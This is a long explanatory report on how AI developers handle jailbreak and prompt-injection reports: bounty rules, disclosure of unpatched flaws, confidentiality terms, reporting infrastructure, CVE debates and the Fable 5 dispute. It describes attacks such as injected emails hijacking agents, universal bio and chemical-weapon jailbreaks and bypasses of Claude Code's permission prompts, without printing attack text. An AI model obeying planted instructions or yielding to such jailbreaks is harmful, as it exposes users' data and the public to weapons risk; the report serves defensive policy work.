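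Google's bounty programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where the model itself behaves in ways its developer didn't intend). A jailbreak that gets Gemini to explain how to make a nerve agent would therefore earn nothing. The exclusion of prompt injections probably applies mainly to direct ones, because Google pays for attacks on a victim's data, including an injection in a stranger's email that makes Gemini change the victim's files. Getting Gemini to delete someone else's documents could earn $20,000.

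The sums are small for Google. In the first year of its AI rewards, it received over 140 reports and paid more than $50,000. About one report in six led to a mitigation, a rate similar to that of its other programmes. By October 2025, total payments had passed $430,000. Most of that may have come from a single invitation-only event in Tokyo, where researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Google paid more than $17 million across all its programmes in 2025.

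### OpenAI asks for reliable attacks and discrete repairs

OpenAI (2026) opened its public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March, for flaws that could cause real harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. The main category covers attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful. These attacks must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. OpenAI also pays for reports of ways to evade account bans and of answers that reveal proprietary information about its models' reasoning.

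The 50% rule makes reports much easier to check. If an attack works half the time, an engineer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Google's staff have said that when a reported attack fails, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong or the attack works only about once in a hundred attempts.

An injection that works 10% of the time is still dangerous, but its finder would not qualify for a reward because the threshold is 50%. The finder could keep refining the attack until it qualified, but a criminal could skip that extra work. The convincing office email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 worked half the time, so it would only just have qualified.

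OpenAI also expects a flaw to have a clear fix. It will consider flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* describes a similar condition for the whole programme and quotes OpenAI's statement that it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". These conditions favour attacks that engineers can stop at one step, as GitHub did when it stopped Copilot Chat from displaying images. For most jailbreaks, the recommended fix would be to train the model or its classifiers better, which closely resembles a general product improvement.

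OpenAI's bounty programme excludes jailbreaks. The examples it gives are mild, such as getting a model to use rude language or to give information that is easy to find with a search engine. For some serious subjects, OpenAI runs private campaigns instead. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five biology questions and initially offered the same amount. OpenAI later doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Since 27 July 2026, only GPT-5.6 has been in scope. Researchers have to apply, and those accepted must keep their findings confidential.

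OpenAI pays much more for flaws in its ordinary software than for reports of abuse and safety risks. Briefly's summary of news coverage, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, gives the top reward in the Safety Bug Bounty as $7,500. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reported an increase in the separate security bounty. Critical flaws in products such as ChatGPT now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and exceptional ones up to $100,000. OpenAI pays extra for a reliable demonstration of the attack because it isolates the bug, if there is one, and helps engineers develop a fix.

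### Anthropic runs separate programmes for biology and cyber

Anthropic's security policy, which covers its websites and systems, excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". The company's public bounty on the HackerOne platform pays for flaws in its infrastructure and code. The May 2026 rules exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to report by email instead.

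The same rules set out what Anthropic pays for flaws it doesn't intend to fix one at a time. Claude Code, its programming agent, asks the user for permission before running certain commands, and researchers have reported ways to bypass this step. Anthropic is working on a broader fix and warns that it will probably close new reports of this kind as duplicates. It pays a single bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause. If Anthropic responds to a report only by adding a warning to its documentation, it may pay the finder $100.

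Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's constitutional classifiers on biological questions. Anthropic gives accepted applicants a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of its latest protected model. It grades the answers for detail and accuracy, using an internal rubric. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier round, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and paid up to $25,000.

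The terms for cyberattacks are very different. When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again, it opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement, but Anthropic pays nothing (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argue that Anthropic made the cyber programme more open because of outside pressure over Fable 5, not because the risk is greater.

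Other developers offer less. Microsoft normally pays nothing for an injection that affects only the attacker, although some jailbreak reports can be in scope under its severity criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks and other problems with model content from their programmes. SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting these problems.

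Someone who has found a jailbreak therefore has these options:

| Developer | Where the report goes | Who can send one | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology bounty | Accepted applicants | $50,000 |
| Anthropic | Biology bounty | Accepted applicants | $35,000 |
| Anthropic | Cyber programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | None |
| Anthropic | Email, for other jailbreaks | Anyone | None |
| Google | Feedback buttons in its products | Any user | None |
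| SpaceXAI | Email | Anyone | None |

### What the money buys

A bounty works well when a product has a limited number of bugs. Suppose a program contains 200 serious bugs, and its maker pays $5,000 each for reports of 100 of them, which is somewhat less than Google's Tokyo event paid per report on average. The maker spends $500,000, patches all 100 and halves the number left for attackers to find. The remaining bugs are probably harder to find, since people tend to find the easy ones first. New versions will add more bugs, but attackers can no longer use the 100 that were patched.

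Suppose a developer pays $5,000 each for 100 jailbreaks, or $500,000 in total, and blocks every one. If an attacker can find a new variant for less than $100, replacing all 100 would cost less than $10,000, leaving the attacker barely worse off.

Researchers can find variants just as cheaply. Someone who spends $100 on a variant and sells it for $5,000 makes $4,900 and can do the same again the next day. The developer could refuse to pay for variants of jailbreaks it already knows, but it would have to decide what counts as a variant, which is the problem Google described. It would probably also spend a lot of time arguing with people whose reports it closed as duplicates.

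The examples are still useful to a developer for training its classifiers. In the rapid-response experiments by Peng and colleagues, one example of a technique was enough to block most similar attacks. The first report of a new technique may therefore be far more valuable than later reports of it. If the 100 jailbreaks came from ten techniques, a developer that paid once for each technique would spend $50,000 and learn nearly as much.

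Bounties also do more good when jailbreaks are expensive to find. If SpaceXAI offered $50,000 for each universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5, one reward could pay for finding more than 800 others, at FAR.AI's estimate of about $58 each. The company would do better to spend the money on defences that its competitors already use. For Fable 5, by contrast, an attacker whose universal jailbreak is fixed may have to spend thousands of dollars to find another, so each report improves safety more.

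An expert might find a jailbreak more cheaply than an automated search does, but the comparison still suggests that a bounty is most useful after a developer has made its model hard to break. Before that, reports mostly confirm what the developer could have learned for free from public jailbreaks.

A bounty can also help a developer measure its defences. Anthropic wants its biology programme to continuously assess its safeguards and test whether its monitoring detects attacks. If skilled people try for months and nobody wins $50,000, that is some evidence that the model is hard to jailbreak, though the evidence is weaker if the best people never applied. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a potential participant in OpenAI's biology bounty who was interested in the subject but thought signing a confidentiality agreement was "a lot to ask".

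### Why developers pay for biology and for universal jailbreaks

The most obvious reason to pay for biology jailbreaks is the harm they could cause. Suppose a jailbreak could contribute to an attack that causes $1 billion of damage. A reward of $50,000 is worth paying if it reduces the chance of that attack by more than one in 20,000. This argument doesn't apply to a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear.

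Biology bounties also avoid some of the problems Google cited for excluding jailbreaks. OpenAI sets five questions and pays the full reward only for a jailbreak that gets answers to all of them. This gives the company a clear test of success, although someone still has to judge whether the answers are good enough. At least under the original GPT-5.5 terms, only the first universal jailbreak won the $25,000, so OpenAI didn't have to compare it with later ones to decide whom to pay. Developers can also tolerate strict classifiers in biology, which make jailbreaks rarer and harder to find, so each report is more valuable.

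OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty paid $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that unlocked all ten questions, and $10,000 to a team that needed several prompts to get the same ten answers. The single prompt is more dangerous because its finder could give it to a novice, who could then use it on untested questions, where a collection of narrow jailbreaks would be less useful.

Rewards also compete with other ways to make money from a jailbreak. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, a malicious researcher may have an incentive to sell one on the black market. Finders can also enter contests, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prize money for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies. A contest with a fixed prize fund avoids the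 problem of endless variants, because the organisers pay the same total whether participants find 100 jailbreaks or 10,000.

Anthropic's decision to pay for biology jailbreaks but not cyber ones is harder to explain. Cyber jailbreaks may be more common and more varied, since attackers can disguise a harmful request as ordinary security work. Many would also unlock only requests inside Fable 5's wide safety margin, which Anthropic blocks as a precaution. Paying for every report could therefore be expensive and produce little. But Anthropic could still offer a reward for the few jailbreaks that are both universal and dangerous. Without one, a researcher who needs weeks to find such a jailbreak has little financial reason to try. The outside pressure that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe may explain why the programme is open to everyone, but not why it is unpaid.

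Anthropic's questions concern biological threats, so a jailbreak that works only for chemical weapons or explosives would not qualify. Universal techniques often work in several subjects, and someone who found one could try it on the biology questions, but only if Anthropic had accepted that person into the programme.

### When "out of scope" becomes nobody's job

A company can read and act on a report it won't pay for. Critics worry that, in practice, excluding a problem from the bounty means nobody at the company has to deal with it. Google is a good test of this because it says it wants jailbreak reports but asks people to send them through the feedback buttons in its products.

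Google has a practical reason for this. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, say that the buttons record details that its safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour, such as the model version and the user's context. The earlier account of the bounty's first year supports them. Google's staff sometimes couldn't reproduce an attack even with a well-written report and a clear video, because closely related models respond differently and the same model can change over time.

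Kotsovinos and Flynn add that the remedy is long-term safety training across the whole model. A bounty team normally passes a bug to the engineers responsible for one product, who fix it and close the report. For a jailbreak, there may be no equivalent team and no obvious point at which to close the report. A large collection of flagged answers may be more useful for training than individual reports.

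Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried reporting a jailbreak through Google's feedback buttons. They could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it as unsafe or as a harmful action, but they received no acknowledgement and could not find out whether anyone had acted. A second option let them report unlawful content, but the form carried a warning that submitting it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken". Neither option let them describe how the jailbreak worked, which is a serious problem for a universal jailbreak because the method matters far more than any single answer. Someone at Google would have to notice one thumbs-down among many other complaints and work out from the conversation that the same technique would work for hundreds of other requests.

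They also dispute that repairs have to be slow, because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The rapid-response experiments support this, at least for attacks that closely resemble the examples. Google is right that making a model more robust in general takes longer. But if a report reached someone able to act on it, Google could block the reported technique within days and continue the longer work afterwards.

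Google's need for technical details doesn't justify the lack of a reply. A reporting form could ask for a description of the method, attach the conversation and model version with the user's consent, and return a reference number. Google had considered at least part of this by 2024, when it said it would explore ways to collect the details needed to reproduce AI bugs while protecting users' privacy.

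Having an email address for reports doesn't guarantee a reply either. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's address for such reports, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated response. This is one person's account of one report, and the company may have acted without telling him. In its bounty rules, Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but it makes no separate promise there about jailbreaks sent by email.

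Gleave has had a somewhat better experience, because FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release and he knows people at those companies. He and Barton-Cooper say that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are and don't guarantee that they will act. They have also needed personal contacts to get findings to the right team, and most people who discover a jailbreak don't have such contacts.

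Developers could object that an open channel is expensive even without rewards. If a company received 20,000 jailbreak reports a year and spent half an hour on each, the work would take 10,000 hours, or between five and six full-time employees. Many of the reports would describe rude answers or repeat something already on a public forum. AI tools also make it easy to produce plausible reports of flaws that don't exist. Anthropic reserves the right to close AI-written reports in its software bounty if they are false or purely theoretical.

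A company can reduce this work by asking for better evidence. For example, it could accept only jailbreaks that work on several requests from a published list of safe substitutes for harmful requests, and check them automatically before an employee reads them. Users could still report everything else with the thumbs-down button. Anthropic's cyber programme is open and unpaid, which shows that at least one developer considers such a channel manageable for a single model and subject.

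Even a developer with good economic reasons not to pay for jailbreaks can give finders a reply and some protection. In 2024, OpenAI refused to pay for most problems with its models and sent people to a feedback form, but it offered safe harbour for research that followed its policy, which meant it promised not to take action against researchers who tested in good faith. Someone who has spent weeks on a universal jailbreak may want money as well, but someone who finds one by accident may only need to know that a person at the company has read the report, and is more likely to post it publicly if nobody answers.

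## Disclosing a flaw that will not be patched

An embargo meant to last until a flaw is fixed has no end date if the vendor decides not to fix it. The researcher who found the flaw then has to choose between staying silent indefinitely and publishing something that attackers may be able to use for years.

A researcher whose report has been declined owes the vendor little, because she was keeping quiet in exchange for a fix. A vendor that has called the behaviour expected also can't easily object when someone describes it. LayerX, Tenable and Trend Micro all published their findings after vendors turned them down. But the researcher still has a duty to avoid making things worse for the people an attack could harm, who had no part in that exchange.

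### How publication changes the risk

Publishing a flaw helps users protect themselves. A user who learns of the calendar attack can turn Claude's permission prompts back on, and a company that learns its assistant follows planted instructions can remove its access to email. Publicity may also push the vendor to reconsider, although it didn't in the calendar case.

The researcher may not be telling attackers anything new, either. Of the flaws in ordinary software that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026, about 23% were exploited on or before the day of disclosure, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck reported in The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws*.

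The same figures also support caution. The median delay between disclosure and the first confirmed attack was 80 days, so most of the known attacks began well after the flaw became public. VulnCheck's data can't show that publication caused them. But many users will have installed a patch within 80 days if one exists, whereas if the flaw is never patched, everyone who hasn't taken precautions stays exposed indefinitely.

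Suppose a few attackers already know about a flaw in an assistant and harm 20 of its users a year. The researcher could publish the full attack, which makes attacks five times as common, or a warning that omits the attacker's text, which increases attacks by only a fifth. In either case, 30% of users protect themselves.

| What the researcher does | Attacks, compared with silence | Users still exposed | Victims per year |
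|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 1 × | 100% | 20 |
| Publishes the full attack, with no patch | 5 × | 70% | 70 |
| Publishes only a warning, with no patch | 1.2 × | 70% | about 17 |
| Publishes the full attack after a patch | 5 × | 5% | 5 |

In general, publishing reduces the number of victims if

k × (1 − s) < 1

where k is the factor by which attacks increase and s is the share of users who protect themselves. If publication doubles the attacks, more than half of the users have to act before it does any good. If attackers already know the flaw, k is close to 1 and publication helps even if few users respond. The numbers in the table are invented, and a skilled attacker could reconstruct some attacks from a good warning, so the advantage of leaving out the details may fade with time.

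### A flaw that users can avoid

The calendar attack is a good candidate for publication because users can easily protect themselves by making Claude ask before it runs code or by disconnecting the calendar. To decide whether to do so, they need to know which product is affected, what an attacker could do and which setting to change, but not the text of the malicious event.

A warning can also be too vague. "AI assistants may follow hidden instructions" is true of nearly every assistant, so nobody can tell from it what to change, and outsiders can't check whether the researcher is right. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) point out that claims about a machine learning model have to meet statistical standards that the disclosure process for ordinary software doesn't require. A researcher can therefore report how many times she tried the attack and how often it worked, which helps readers judge the danger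 and gives attackers very little. She can share the working attack privately with companies that need to test their own systems.

A public warning about a flaw that will not be patched may reach too few users. A researcher can't message everyone who has installed an extension, though the vendor often can. If only 2% of users act on the warning, even a small increase in attacks outweighs the benefit, which is another reason to leave out the attack text.

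### A jailbreak that the public cannot block

Now suppose the researcher has found a universal jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make chemical weapons, and the developer has declined to act. People can't protect themselves from a chemical attack by changing a setting, so s in the formula is zero. Any increase in attacks therefore makes matters worse, unless publication leads the developer to block the jailbreak.

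A finished jailbreak prompt published on social media reaches people who have neither the skills nor the software to find their own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training its members in jailbreaking, and such a group could use a published prompt immediately. The prompt would hardly help an attacker who already had the skills and software if universal jailbreaks are as cheap to find as FAR.AI estimated for Grok 4.5.

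The researcher can put pressure on the developer without releasing the prompt, as FAR.AI's leaderboard does by reporting how many universal jailbreaks work on each model. Customers and legislators have a legitimate interest in that number, and it isn't enough to jailbreak anything. Publishing the prompt would be hard to justify even after the developer declines to fix the flaw, except perhaps when the prompt is already circulating so widely that publication makes no difference.

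### Between silence and full publication

A researcher can describe the type of flaw and its consequences without explaining how to exploit it. How much this protects people depends on how much of the method she describes. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing a prompt, because more people can use the prompt. But in CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum says a method that the UK's AI Security Institute published in February 2026 made jailbreaks easier to find again. The institute presumably judged that developers would learn more from the method than attackers would. A researcher whose report has been declined can't assume that, since the developer has already said it won't act.

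The researcher can also set a date for publishing the flaw. Anthropic does this when it finds flaws in other people's software. The shorter deadlines it will use from 2027 apply even if no patch exists, unless it has a compelling security reason not to publish. If the software's maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, Anthropic takes the flaw to an outside coordinator and keeps to its deadline. The policy doesn't generally cover flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic.

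Fixed disclosure deadlines suit a weapons jailbreak less well because the prompt may be just as dangerous after 90 days. At the deadline, the researcher could instead publish a summary that gives the name of the model, the kind of harm, the success rate and what the developer did about it, and continue to withhold the prompt.

Telling other developers is often the most useful step, since a technique that one company declines to block may also work on the models of a company that would block it. Researchers can also tell governments, which can act where the public can't. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models and could check a finding that a developer disputes. But a government may react more strongly than the researcher intended, as when the US restricted access to Claude Fable 5 within days of hearing about a jailbreak.

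### What confidentiality agreements cover

Researchers who join the biology bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic give up most of these options. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the terms, Anthropic's participants may not disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Neither set of terms clearly allows a participant to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

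Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the agreements protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public. They describe OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, so anyone who refuses to sign, or isn't accepted, may have no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak. They also object that developers grade the severity of these reports themselves, often against unpublished criteria, even though a low grade makes their models look safer.

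Both authors have a stake in this. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and governments, and Barton-Cooper is the researcher whose report to SpaceXAI got only an automated reply. Anyone can check the wording they quote, but their view of the companies' motives deserves more caution. Their suggestion that some developers stay silent for fear of legal liability, for instance, is plausible but hard to verify from outside.

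Developers have good reasons for some confidentiality. OpenAI's policy on assigning CVE numbers (2025) explains that keeping an ordinary vulnerability private can protect users until a solution or "sufficient mitigation" is in place. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication of a jailbreak could cause serious harm. Resolved jailbreaks may also be worth keeping secret. Variants may still work after a developer blocks the original, as the rapid-response experiments showed, so a published prompt could give attackers a starting point. The answers collected in a biology bounty would be dangerous even if the developer had blocked the prompt completely.

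These reasons justify keeping prompts and answers secret, but they don't justify preventing a participant from ever saying that she found a universal jailbreak in a certain model and that the developer took four months to block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements to allow such a general account after a fix or an agreed period, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. Anthropic's unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already comes close, since participants may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic might reply that a leaked biology jailbreak could do more damage than a cyber one, but that is a reason to review summaries carefully before publication, not to forbid them.

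The complaint about grading is also fair in part. Vendors of ordinary software score flaws in their own products too, but anyone can apply CVSS and publish a rival score, as LayerX did. Under a confidentiality agreement, a finder who thinks the developer has graded her jailbreak too low can't take her evidence to anyone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose published criteria and an appeal to an independent expert. A company could still overrule the expert, but only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in its published statistics. Publishing detailed criteria for weapons answers might show attackers which details matter, so developers may need to share some criteria only with the experts.

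Strict terms can also backfire. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign a confidentiality agreement to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not be paid. Skilled people who agree with her can stay out of the programme and publish what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many jailbreakers already do this on X.

### Permission to test

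A researcher who hasn't signed anything may still hesitate to report a jailbreak because she had to break the developer's rules to find it. Most usage policies forbid attempts to obtain weapons instructions. A company's safe harbour may not apply if its security programme excludes jailbreaks. Her report could then be evidence against her, and she might lose her account.

In January 2026, the bounty platform HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, a company that adopts it recognises good-faith AI research as authorised, refrains from legal action and grants limited exemptions from its terms of service. The company also agrees to support researchers if a third party pursues them over authorised work.

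The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. A researcher who wants to test a jailbreak on four companies' models needs a safe harbour from all four, and a company that refuses may be the one whose model most needs testing. A safe harbour also doesn't require a company to fix anything. The commitments Help Net Security lists concern testing more than publication, so a researcher could have full permission to look for a flaw and still be bound by an agreement not to discuss it.

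Companies cannot protect people who report flaws from some criminal laws. If a model produces sexual images of children, possessing them may be a crime, even for someone who wants to report the problem. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that few reporting systems give any guidance on this.

### Sending one report to every affected developer

In 2024, a workshop on outside evaluation of AI called for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better infrastructure for sharing findings. Shayne Longpre and others developed these ideas in a 2025 paper on how third parties should disclose flaws. *FLARE-AI* is an attempt to build part of that infrastructure.

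Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but most identified the model only by name, although a developer may also need the version and how the user accessed it. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Someone who finds a flaw and wants to warn everyone has to fill in each form separately, which could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

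FLARE-AI is a website that replaces these forms with one:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the site directs her to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the report.
2. She fills in six required fields, and as many as 30 if she has the information.
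3. The site produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and she downloads it.
4. She chooses who should receive it from a list of developers, security agencies and databases. The site preselects those it judges relevant.

By default, the site doesn't store reports. Longpre and colleagues chose this partly because a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers. But the list of recipients creates a similar risk. Some of the databases exist to inform the public, which helps when users can avoid the flaw but is dangerous for a weapons jailbreak. A reporter who leaves every box ticked might accidentally publish her prompt. For the most serious jailbreaks, it would be safer to send the databases only a summary and send the prompt only to those who can block it.

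FLARE-AI's creators released it on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. They consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but have not yet measured whether the system gets more flaws reported or fixed. Developers can still decline the reports they receive through it.

If a developer declines to act on a flaw, CERT/CC, the mediation centre at Carnegie Mellon, could still tell the developer's competitors and the companies that build on its model. CERT/CC is one recipient of FLARE-AI reports, which will arrive through VINCE, its platform for coordinating disclosure. Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC and a specialist AI response team will review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny,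 who leads the AI team, says they can also issue CVE numbers and publish notes about a flaw.

Developers also have their own channel for sharing safety information, under an agreement arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outsiders can't tell how often the companies use it to share jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask them to publish that figure, which seems a modest request, since a count of shared reports would reveal nothing about the attacks.

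Their larger proposal is an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year, grade them by one standard and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Developers would jointly fund rewards, and the clearinghouse would publish how quickly each one fixed the flaws reported to it. This would remove the conflict of interest in grading, though relying on developers for funding could create a new one. The clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many models, the kind of collection that FLARE-AI's creators avoided.

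### The federal clearinghouse and the CNAS proposal

The United States already has an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, but its job is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. An executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told several agencies to create it. The order was a response to AI models that find flaws in ordinary software, and its passage on the clearinghouse doesn't mention jailbreaks or flaws in the models themselves.

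The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. Participation is voluntary, and Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* warned that the main legal protections for companies that share information were authorised only until 30 September 2026. In August, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began using Gold Eagle to check reports and remove duplicates. Valid reports then become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) quoted experts who considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

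A clearinghouse that distributes patches can do little about a flaw that has no patch, but the government could probably extend it to some jailbreaks. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* explains that US law defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help defeat "a security control". If a developer's safeguards count as a security control, a jailbreak easily fits that definition. But CISA's authority to receive reports concerns critical infrastructure, so a jailbreak that helps attack a power grid would fit better than one about nerve agents.

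CNAS proposes a separate process for jailbreaks, run by CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA). These agencies would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on other companies' models. They would then rate the jailbreak on four scales:

- **Universality:** whether it works for one prompt, for many in one field or across several fields.
- **Depth:** whether it works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out on its own.
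- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the resulting information or help is, and whether people could get it elsewhere.
- **Diffusion:** how many people have the jailbreak or could reproduce it.

The rating would determine the response. For a minor jailbreak, a developer might only have to block the technique, while for the most serious ones the government could restrict the model to verified users or cut off public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would be useful when a developer can't block the jailbreak completely.

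This process would give a researcher another place to report a flaw after a developer refuses to fix it, and an official body would reproduce her finding instead of relying on her word or the company's. But the same agencies would "authorize public disclosure", and CNAS doesn't explain what happens if they never do. Even a researcher freed from a company's confidentiality agreement could then need the government's permission to publish. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems to gather intelligence, so it may sometimes prefer that a cyber jailbreak stay secret. Setting a deadline for each decision, and letting the researcher publish a summary if the agencies miss it, would reduce both problems.

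### Whether model flaws should have CVE numbers

A CVE number would put a flaw on public record even if the vendor won't fix it. Customers could then find it when they check which known flaws affect their products. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* argues that AI problems take longer to fix after discovery because they lack such identifiers, though Zafran is a security vendor with a commercial interest in the subject.

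The dispute is about flaws in the models themselves, because flaws in applications that use models already receive identifying numbers, as EchoLeak did. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a more recent application flaw, from August 2026, in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, which developers use to build agents. A crafted prompt might have let an attacker run code without the user's consent, and the entry specifies which version users should install.

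NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE numbers to flaws in models. It proposes two tests for assigning a number: the model must have failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the problem must be specific enough to that model for a number to help users find and repair it. NVIDIA argues that jailbreaks and similar attacks almost always fail both tests, because any model is open to them. It compares them to SQL injection, where the fault lies with the website that passes on the visitor's command, not with the database that runs it. NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model deliberately sabotaged during training, because the sabotage is in a particular file that users can identify and stop using.

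Similarly, a CVE working group told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications of AI models, and it drafted guidance on which of them should get CVE numbers. OpenAI's policy for assigning these numbers excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI also generally doesn't assign them to flaws on its own servers, so even an ordinary security flaw in ChatGPT may never appear in the CVE catalogue.

NVIDIA's argument works well for prompt injection, where an application's developer can limit what the model can do after an attack succeeds. It is less convincing for jailbreaks, in which NVIDIA says the application has failed to detect or limit hostile requests. When one company makes both the model and the chatbot, the application is also its product, so the argument only moves the flaw from the model to the chatbot. FAR.AI's leaderboard also showed that some models are easier to attack than others,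 and a customer choosing between them would want to know about the difference.

The practical objections are stronger. Each CVE number should refer to one flaw, so the people assigning numbers would have the same trouble telling jailbreaks apart as those who run bounty programmes, and the catalogue could fill up with thousands of easily made variants. A developer may also change a hosted model without giving it a new version number, so readers would be unsure whether an entry still applied.

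*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) suggests a separate database for AI vulnerabilities, with its own identifiers, details of the affected model and a severity score designed for AI. For jailbreaks, this seems more promising than extending the CVE system. An entry could cover a whole technique instead of a single prompt, and list which models it worked on, how often and on what date, while only the people able to block the prompt would see it. An ordinary CVE number would be enough for an injection flaw in software that people install, such as Claude's extensions, because users can protect themselves by changing a setting and the entry could tell them which one.

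## How serious a jailbreak must be: the Fable 5 dispute and the rating scales

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a single jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had got Claude Fable 5 to find flaws in software despite its safeguards. The government treated this as a threat to national security, while Anthropic thought it was minor, and there was no agreed scale for rating it. Users lost access to the model for two and a half weeks. Anthropic and then an industry body have since proposed scales for rating jailbreaks, and the Amazon finding is a good test of them.

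### Four days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for everyone. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending software. Anthropic had repeatedly said that the hacking skills of such models were too dangerous for general release, so any way around Fable 5's safeguards was likely to alarm officials.

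*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also said that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models worried him. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. Publicly, Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

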